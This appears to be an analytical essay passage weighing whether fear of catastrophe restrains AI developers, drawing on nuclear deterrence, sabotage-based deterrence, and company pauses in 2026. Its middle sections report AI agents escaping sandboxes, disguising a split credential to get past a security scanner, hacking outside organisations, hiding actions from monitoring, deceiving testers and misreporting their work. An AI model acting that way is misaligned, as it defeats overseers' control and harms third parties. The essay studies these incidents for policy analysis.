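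Better information ended each of these scares. Arkhipov had a clear view of the planes, and Petrov and Brzezinski's aide could compare one warning system with another. Fear of death may have made people check more carefully, but it apparently didn't restrain Savitsky or Brzezinski, who were prepared to fight although they expected to die. They thought the war had already started, so holding back no longer seemed likely to save them. Deterrence depends on such people, because a threat to retaliate works only if someone would carry it out when it was too late to help. AI developers convinced that a rival is about to build a lethal system are in a similar position, and fear of death may restrain them just as little.

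### Safe at the top, less safe below

Mutual assured destruction can also make smaller wars more likely. The political scientist Glenn Snyder pointed out in 1965 that if two countries are confident that neither will start a nuclear war, each can attack the other in lesser ways without much fear. This is called the stability-instability paradox. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998. A year later, Pakistani soldiers crossed into the Kargil district of Indian-held Kashmir, and hundreds of soldiers died on each side before Pakistan withdrew.

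A small war can then grow into a nuclear one. Suppose deterrence cuts the chance of a deliberate nuclear attack from 1% a year to 0.1%, but makes small wars happen every five years instead of every 20. If 2% of small wars become nuclear, the yearly risk from them rises from 0.1% to 0.4%. The total risk still falls, from 1.1% to 0.5%, but the extra small wars cancel a third of the gain from deterring deliberate attacks.

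AI companies could make a similar mistake. If they trust one another never to release an untested superintelligence, they may feel free to take risks with weaker systems, for example by giving them access to power grids or letting them do most of the work of building their successors. A catastrophe could then begin with a system nobody had thought dangerous enough to worry about.

### What 80 quiet years can prove

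The absence of nuclear war in the roughly 80 years since 1945 is still consistent, at the 95% level, with a yearly risk of up to about 3/80, or nearly 4%. This limit comes from the statistical rule of three, by which something that hasn't happened in n years could still have a yearly risk as high as about 3/n.

If the yearly risk of nuclear war were 3.7%, the chance of going 80 years without one would be about 5%. At a yearly risk of 1%, the chance would be 45%, and at 0.1%, 92%. The record makes very high risks implausible, but we can't tell from it whether the yearly risk was one in 100 or one in 1,000. By the same 5% standard, ruling out a yearly risk above 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without a nuclear war.

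The calculation assumes that the risk was the same every year and that one year's outcome didn't affect the next. But the danger was much greater in 1962 than in 1995, and the Cuban crisis frightened both governments into being more careful afterwards. Because the risk varied, the 4% is a limit on its average over the whole period, and the risk this year could be higher. Counting only from 1960, when American submarines with nuclear missiles began their patrols, raises the limit to about 4.5%.

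This reasoning also depends on someone being alive to count the cases, however they turned out. Nobody would be left to record the worst outcome, just as nobody would have been left if a nuclear test had ignited the atmosphere. This problem is less serious for nuclear war than for a hostile superintelligence, because many people would probably survive even a large nuclear war.

*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* says that humanity has avoided nuclear annihilation more through luck than wisdom. But luck can explain only so much. If there had been ten near misses, each with a 50% chance of ending in war, the chance of escaping all ten would have been about one in 1,000. If each had a 10% chance of ending in war, the chance of escaping all ten would have been about 35%, which is high enough for luck to be a believable explanation. So either there were few real near misses or most of them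 were further from war than the stories suggest, perhaps because people usually check a warning before launching nuclear weapons.

The record also can't show how much of the peace was due to fear of nuclear weapons. The political scientist John Mueller argued in 1988 that leaders who remembered the Second World War would have avoided another one anyway. This seems too strong, since memories of the First World War didn't prevent the Second, but there is no Cold War without nuclear weapons to test it against.

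Even if AI proved as safe as nuclear weapons have been, that might not be safe enough. The nuclear record can't rule out a 1% risk per year, which is roughly the yearly risk Hubinger's estimate implies for AI.

### When waiting doesn't protect anyone

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which argued that the size of a shared catastrophe cancels out of the decision to deploy AI, Tan contrasts the AI race with a nuclear standoff. Let V be what a country would gain by disarming its enemy, I the cost of attacking, D the harm from retaliation, and π the chance that a first strike destroys the enemy's weapons before they can be used. If waiting means survival, with a value of zero, attacking first is worthwhile only when V exceeds

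(I + (1 − π)D)/π.

This threshold is also the break-even value in Tan's AI race when the winner takes everything. If I is 1, D is 100 and a first strike has an 80% chance of success, the threshold is again 26.25. The worse the war would be, the more a country must stand to gain before it attacks. A secure second strike raises the threshold further. If submarines cut the attacker's chance of success to 10%, the threshold rises to 910 with D still at 100.

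Waiting offers less protection in the AI race than in a nuclear standoff. A country that doesn't launch its missiles avoids the war, but in Tan's model a developer that doesn't deploy its AI still faces the disaster its rival may cause.

In real situations, waiting can avoid just part of the expected harm. The table extends Tan's formula to these cases, assuming that the winner takes everything, the deployment cost is 1 and the chance of success is 80%.

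| Share of the expected harm that waiting avoids | Threshold when D is 100 | Threshold when D is 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tan's AI race) | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| One tenth | 3.75 | 26.25 |
| Half | 13.75 | 126.25 |
| All (Tan's nuclear standoff) | 26.25 | 251.25 |

Fear starts to matter again even if waiting offers only a little protection. A developer who sees a one in ten chance that the rival will also hold back avoids a tenth of the expected harm by waiting. When D is 1,000, that raises the threshold from 1.25 to 26.25. Tan's bleak result therefore holds only if the developer is almost certain that the rival will go ahead.

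Tan also assumes that waiting is safe in the nuclear case, but it wasn't safe for Schelling's householder or for countries with missiles on open launch pads. Governments had to spend heavily to make it safe. Some writers on AI want governments to do something similar. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw on what stabilised the Cold War and recommend making the American AI industry more resilient, which they hope will deter conflict without slowing technological progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, also prefers resilience and mutual restraint to threats of preventive war.

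A country that comes second in the AI race may also be less helpless than Tan assumes. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) points out that a country with powerful AI could dominate a nuclear rival only if it could reduce the harm from retaliation to a level it could bear, which would be technically very difficult. The race model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) allows for a "safe loss", in which the rival wins but the loser remains safe. Russia's nuclear-armed submarines might therefore protect it from an American government with superintelligence, but they would not protect it from a superintelligence that nobody controlled.

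### Other differences between bombs and AI

A nuclear attack normally requires someone to decide to attack, so a president who doesn't want a nuclear war can refuse to order one. The false alarms show that this protection is incomplete. An AI developer, by contrast, could cause a catastrophe without intending to, by releasing a system they believe is safe or by testing it carelessly before release.

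The effects of nuclear weapons are also much less open to dispute than the risks of AI. Leaders have seen photographs of Hiroshima, and their scientists can calculate what a bomb would do to Moscow or Chicago. AI researchers disagree by a factor of 25 or more about the chance of extinction, so an executive who wants to continue can easily find a respected expert who isn't worried.

For most of the Cold War, two governments controlled nearly all nuclear weapons, and each could usually tell who was threatening it. Frontier AI is being developed by several companies, and one bad judgement by any of them could be enough to cause a catastrophe. These companies also have a financial incentive to continue. A president loses nothing by not launching missiles for another day, but an AI company that stops development may lose customers, staff and investors within months.

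Some of the differences between AI and nuclear deterrence favour AI. Deterrence requires thousands of weapons to be ready at short notice, so a false alarm caused by a bear or a cloud could threaten civilisation. AI companies could show restraint without threatening anybody, and they have no reason to hurt one another's families. Shah was right that the developers' shared danger doesn't depend on an enemy's decision, but this also means they can't remove it by persuading an enemy to be reasonable.

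### They raced to build the weapons

The Cold War is a much less reassuring precedent if developing AI is more like building bombs than dropping them. Both superpowers knew that a nuclear war could destroy them, but they still built far more weapons than they needed to deter each other. The world's stockpile reached about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Some of the build-up made deterrence more secure, because a country with more missiles is harder to disarm. But every new weapon could also be stolen, or dropped or launched by mistake.

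The shared danger of nuclear war did produce some agreements. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Washington and Moscow could take hours to arrive, and in June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a direct line. That August, they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water. In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles and their defences against missiles. By limiting defences, each government agreed to leave most of its own people unprotected. This made the other government less nervous, because a country that could shoot down a retaliatory strike might be tempted to attack first.

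The superpowers' arms agreements often restricted what was easiest to give up. The 1963 test ban allowed underground tests, and both sides continued them. The 1972 limits applied to missiles but not to warheads, so both sides put more warheads on each missile. Fear led the superpowers to negotiate, but they gave up most of their weapons only after relations improved in the late 1980s, and the global stockpile is now about 12,000 warheads. The timing of these cuts fits *Racing to the Precipice*, in which teams take more precautions when losing to a rival seems less bad.

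### Deterring AI projects with sabotage

In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a version of deterrence for AI. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then headed the data company Scale AI. They expect that if one state tries to dominate the others with superintelligence, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds, which they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). A rival might start with a covert cyberattack and, if that failed, bomb the data centres. Knowing this, no state would try to dominate the others.

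The proposal would supply some of what Tan's AI race lacks, because a government that could stop its rival's project could wait without losing the race. But it relies on attacking before the danger arrives, whereas nuclear deterrence relies on retaliating afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, say the comparison with nuclear weapons was meant only to help explain the idea. They still borrow from the 1972 treaty in wanting states not to protect their AI projects against sabotage in ways that would alarm rivals.

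A main criticism of applying deterrence to AI is that governments can't see one another's progress clearly enough. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold notes that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed far less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. A government that misses such an advance may act too late, and one that mistakes an ordinary data centre for a superintelligence project may start a needless war. If each monthly assessment of a rival had a 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in ten years would be about 70%. Each side may also attack early because it expects the other to do so, as in Schelling's example of the armed householder and burglar.

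Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information would be dangerous in any race to superintelligence, with or without their proposal, and they want inspections and regular talks to make mistakes less likely. This is a fair point, but a government that has prepared to bomb data centres can do more damage by acting on bad information than one that hasn't.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argue in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that the threat of sabotage may not give a state a reason to stop, because it loses its project whether it stops or is sabotaged. Suppose success is worth 100 and there is an 80% chance of sabotage. If sabotage destroys only the project, continuing is worth 20 on average and stopping is worth nothing. The threat works only if sabotage is worse for the state than stopping. If sabotage also destroyed equipment worth 30, continuing would be worth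 −4 on average. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that rivals could raise the pressure in steps, and that a state would have to spend heavily on protecting its project, which would slow the project even if nobody attacked.

They want the threat to apply especially to fully automated AI research, in which AI systems design their successors without human help. One critic, David Abecassis, thinks this could produce superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for anyone to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months or years. If Hendrycks and Khoja are right, the threat of sabotage might restrain developers who don't believe their own system is dangerous, because they would only have to believe that a foreign government thought so.

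## Have AI companies and their staff slowed down when they saw danger?

Divers, bankers and nuclear states offer only indirect evidence about AI developers. There is some direct evidence from 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each stopped or delayed work and their systems repeatedly did things nobody had asked for.

We would expect leaders who fear for their lives to slow down whenever the danger rises, even if nobody outside the company knows about it, and to accept larger losses when the danger is larger. If they mainly fear lawsuits, regulators and bad press, we would expect them to slow down when an incident becomes public or is about to. A slowdown after a public incident fits either motive, because the incident also gives leaders new information about how dangerous the systems are. The most useful cases are those where a company found a problem privately and had to give up something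 valuable to deal with it. Even these cases can't show whether leaders feared death or were concerned for other people, because both motives would lead to the same decision.

### The pauses of 2026

| Date | What the company stopped or delayed | What had happened | How long, and what followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| By about June | OpenAI: staff access to a model that works alone for long periods | The model got around security restrictions | Limited access returned some weeks before OpenAI disclosed the pause on 20 July |
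| July and August | OpenAI: training of its latest models intended for release | OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | Two weeks, but the largest planned run waited until 28 August |
| 7 August | OpenAI: parts of the development of GPT-6 Astra | Internal tests suggested it might be extremely good at hacking | Release began on 3 September |
| August | Anthropic: outside hacking tests and its riskier training environments | Anthropic had found that its models hacked three organisations during tests | Several weeks for the training environments |
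| By 15 September | Meta: a Muse model | A Muse model had hacked another company during a test | Mark Zuckerberg cited the delay while arguing that the industry needn't slow down |
| Late September | OpenAI: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent got around internet restrictions on 20 September | Training resumed on 1 October |
| 28 September | OpenAI: release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Internal tests found deception and unauthorised actions | Cancelled, but OpenAI is still refining the underlying model |
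| 30 November | Anthropic: early training of its next model, and general release of some advanced models | No incident, according to Dario Amodei | Training moved from November to January, perhaps later |

We know only about the pauses that companies disclosed or reporters uncovered. Companies may have held back other systems without telling anyone, or noticed dangers privately and carried on.

### What OpenAI did before the public knew

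The earliest pause in the table is the clearest case of a company being cautious in private. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the model behaved during limited use inside the company. Staff told it to post some results only on Slack, their messaging service. It spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox (the barrier between a program and the outside world) and then published the results on a public website. On another task, a security scanner blocked the model from using a login credential, so the model split the credential into two pieces and disguised them to get past the scanner.

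OpenAI suspended access, wrote new tests based on these failures, and built a monitor that follows a whole session and can interrupt it. No public scandal had forced the company to do this. But the pause probably cost little, since it affected one model that customers couldn't yet use. OpenAI also had a commercial reason to fix a model that published things against instructions.

A few weeks later, OpenAI responded much less cautiously to another private warning. Agents taking a hacking test had found ways onto the internet and were sharing them on an improvised message board. By 4 July they had caused an outage in some of the company's internal software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the episode, the security team blocked one of their routes and removed exposed passwords, and the tests resumed. Just over a week after the outage, agents broke into Hugging Face.

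The people who resumed the tests had as much reason to want to live as those who had suspended the earlier model. They seem to have treated the outage as a security fault they could repair. Fear of death could have stopped them only if they had seen the outage as a sign of something worse.

### What OpenAI did afterwards

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models on research computers where they could execute code or reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful actions, for its latest models intended for release. Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that the company's new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the work being monitored.

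These were substantial sacrifices, but the attack was already notorious, so a company that cared only about its reputation might have made them too. The slowdown of Astra is more informative, because it followed internal tests of a model that had played no part in the attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI's rules required the slowdown. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires strong safeguards during the development of a model that reaches the "Critical" level of danger, whether or not the company plans to release it.

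A rule written in advance can restrain a company even when its leaders are in a hurry. But OpenAI's leaders can reject the recommendations of the internal group that oversees its Preparedness Framework, so enforcing the framework's rules still depends partly on them.

OpenAI concluded on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level and that its safeguards were good enough for release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes one test that gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The previous model tried to cheat 56% of the time, and Astra never did. On 3 September, 27 days after announcing the slowdown, the company began releasing Astra. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era," according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

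IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reports that less than three weeks after the launch, an agent in a training run got past OpenAI's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run, then halted similar work on all its most capable models. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that the wider halt came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites. Either the private discovery in training or the public embarrassment over the websites could explain the decision.

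Training resumed on 1 October, at most 11 days after the halt began. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The company didn't announce the restart until 23 October. On 22 October, two outside evaluators, METR and Redwood Research, had reported weaknesses from a review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators hadn't verified this.

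A short pause can be sincere. If a leak takes ten days to fix, waiting another year does little more to fix it. But these pauses lasted about as long as the repairs, and nobody claims that the repairs solved the problem of controlling superintelligence. Leaders who feared that problem would eventually need a reason to stop other than the latest leak.

### The model OpenAI didn't release

OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of the results of its own tests, at some commercial cost. The model was better than its predecessor at finishing complex tasks but worse at staying within its instructions. *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* (Digital Trends) reports that it sometimes used outside tools when this could be unsafe and was less reliable when explaining what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment,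 there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, argued in 2025 that the company was leaning towards releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger, according to Fortune (2025). OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra counts against this criticism, because nobody had such evidence about the model.

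However, businesses don't want to buy an assistant that misreports its own work, so OpenAI might have cancelled the release even if nobody there feared extinction. It also had other new products to sell, having launched two other GPT-6 models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

### Anthropic drops a pledge, then slows down

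Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models improve. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

This seems to count against the survival argument, since Anthropic's leaders were among those most worried about catastrophe. But if a company is level with its rivals, pausing might hardly delay the dangerous system, because the rivals could build it instead, and that could explain the change. Either fear or greed could have led Anthropic's leaders to want the promise removed, so the change mainly shows that fear of death didn't make the company keep an expensive commitment that its rivals didn't share.

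In August, Anthropic argued in a risk report that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as its existing safeguards held. OpenAI announced a pause within days, and Axios wrote that OpenAI had "blink[ed] first", according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted some tests and training environments after all.

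Anthropic announced on 30 November that it would delay training its next model by six weeks. The decision didn't follow a new incident, and Amodei said he could extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January" (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* (Business Today) reports that the company is moving well over 100 technical staff to security, alignment and monitoring, while smaller research projects continue. Amodei called six weeks a significant delay given the competition, and he had no firm promise that rivals would wait.

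Reputation could still be part of the explanation. Anthropic had sold shares to the public 11 days earlier, and many people in AI safety had begun to criticise it. Its share price rose after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), so the founders didn't visibly lose money by making it. Investors may have thought the delay would prevent a costly accident, or that it was too short to matter.

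A rough calculation suggests that a founder's wish to survive could justify a six-week delay by itself if risk aversion (γ) is 2, but not if it is 1. Suppose the next system carries a 10% risk of catastrophe, and safety work removes 10% of the remaining risk each year. Six weeks of work then lowers the risk by about 0.12 percentage points. For the founder who spends 100 times the average, that reduction is worth about $2 million if γ is 1 and about $140 million if it is 2. If the delay cut Anthropic's value by 0.1%, a co-founder would lose about $18 million.

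Someone who thought the danger was high and immediate would have reason to delay much longer. Bostrom found that, at the same rate of safety progress, the best delay was about a year for a 20% risk and zero for a 5% risk. Pauses of a few weeks are therefore consistent with leaders believing that today's models are fairly safe and that the serious danger lies ahead. They are harder to reconcile with a belief that the next model has a 20% chance of killing everyone.

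### Who has promised to go slower?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei asked for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the speed of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised to match Anthropic's commitment, and Musk posted "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI. Zuckerberg disagreed that everyone needed to slow down.

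On 29 September, six companies signed a White House accord with President Trump. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". A few days earlier, he had said that the United States wouldn't be "putting on brakes". In November, Amodei went further and asked for laws. The table compares what these promises and proposals require.

| Promise or proposal | Who has agreed | What it requires | Does it limit speed? |
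|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators inside companies (September) | Anthropic and OpenAI | Letting outsiders examine the company's work from within | No |
| White House accord (September) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | No |
| Anthropic's own measures (November) | Anthropic | A six-week delay, and a 14-day wait before newly trained models help with research on future ones | Slightly |
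| Amodei's proposed laws (November) | Nobody is bound yet | Risk assessments, independent tests, a wait of 60 to 90 days and rules on the pace of development | Yes |

The waiting periods are meant to stop AI systems from rapidly improving their successors without human control. If a company produced a better model every four months, a 14-day wait would take up about an eighth of that time, and a 60- to 90-day wait would take up half to three-quarters. Safety research could continue during the wait.

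Signing the accord is weak evidence of fear because, as Gan noted, signatories can still choose their own speed. Outside evaluators might slow a company indirectly, by finding problems that its leaders feel obliged to fix.

Amodei still doesn't want to stop AI altogether. In his November essay, quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he argues that authoritarian states mustn't build AI first and that it can be built safely, adding, "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". His restraint therefore depends on his own judgement of whether AI can be built safely, which is the question a founder is most likely to be too optimistic about.

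### Would a slowdown protect the leading companies?

Critics have accused Amodei of stoking fear to protect his company's position. Ojha rejects the charge in *Dario Dissects the Power and Peril of AI*, because Amodei seems honest in his January 2026 essay and takes opposing arguments seriously. Quartz wrote that the same essay "reads as a positioning statement". Neither judgement about his tone reveals much about his motives, since a sincere person can also want to make money.

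The details of a rule show more clearly whom it favours. If mandatory safety testing cost every company $500 million a year, it would take 1% of a company's $50 billion revenue but half of a company's $1 billion revenue, which would protect large companies from small ones. A waiting period for unusually capable models would instead hold back the leader while others catch up. Amodei's proposals include both kinds of rule, so they don't consistently favour Anthropic.

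A leader who cares only about profit may also want every company to slow down together. In Gan's model, all the companies would be better off under a common speed limit, just as firms in other industries might gain from agreeing to spend less on advertising. So a leader's support for a joint slowdown doesn't show whether they fear death or want higher profits.

A company that slows down when its rivals don't provides better evidence, since it gives them a chance to catch up. OpenAI slowed down alone in August, while Anthropic was arguing that it had no need to pause, and Anthropic did the same in November. A wish to hold back competitors doesn't explain either decision well. Fear for the company's reputation could still explain both, and the longest known delays came after the whole industry was under pressure to be careful. The clearest test would be a case in which a company privately withheld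 a profitable system for many months, with no scandal and no obvious fault that would have deterred customers. None of the pauses in 2026 meets all these conditions.

### Why worried employees stay

Companies usually pay AI researchers partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's property, only after a certain time. An engineer who resigns barely reduces their own risk of death, so even a badly frightened engineer has no selfish reason to give up $1 million in unvested shares.

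Staying at an AI company is therefore weak evidence that an employee feels safe, and people who give up a lot of money to leave are probably acting more on conscience than fear. NDTV reported that Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, before his shares had vested, warning that AI could kill everyone. He could expect leaving to make him hardly any safer, but it did draw attention, including a public reply from Hubinger. If Coxon hoped to change what other people did, quitting publicly may have been more effective than keeping his job.

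Speaking out can also cost employees money, as it could have cost Kokotajlo. OpenAI used to ask departing staff to promise not to criticise the company, and stopped only after the practice became public in May 2024. The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, asking for protection when they criticise their employers. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI didn't give their names.

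Other people leave one AI company for another. Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, resigned in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic later that month. His departure shows he thought OpenAI was too careless, but he evidently didn't think he should stop working at a frontier developer.

Employees who want to make AI safer also have a defensible reason to stay. Suppose 300 of a company's 1,000 employees are seriously worried, and 100 of them resign. If only 10% of their replacements are worried, the share of worried staff falls from 30% to 21%. The remaining employees may then find it harder to object to a dangerous project. But people can also use this argument to justify staying indefinitely, especially when their influence is hard to measure and they have a clear financial reason to stay.

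Employees can avoid some of these problems by acting together. A joint letter such as "Pacing the Frontier", by AI company employees, lets people speak without giving up their jobs, and a company can't replace hundreds of specialists as easily as one. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, the chief executive, for not being consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within days. They were defending him and, in many cases, a planned sale of their shares. Employees who wanted a slower pace could make the same threat, but each would need to believe that enough colleagues would join in, much as each company needs to believe that the others would slow down too.
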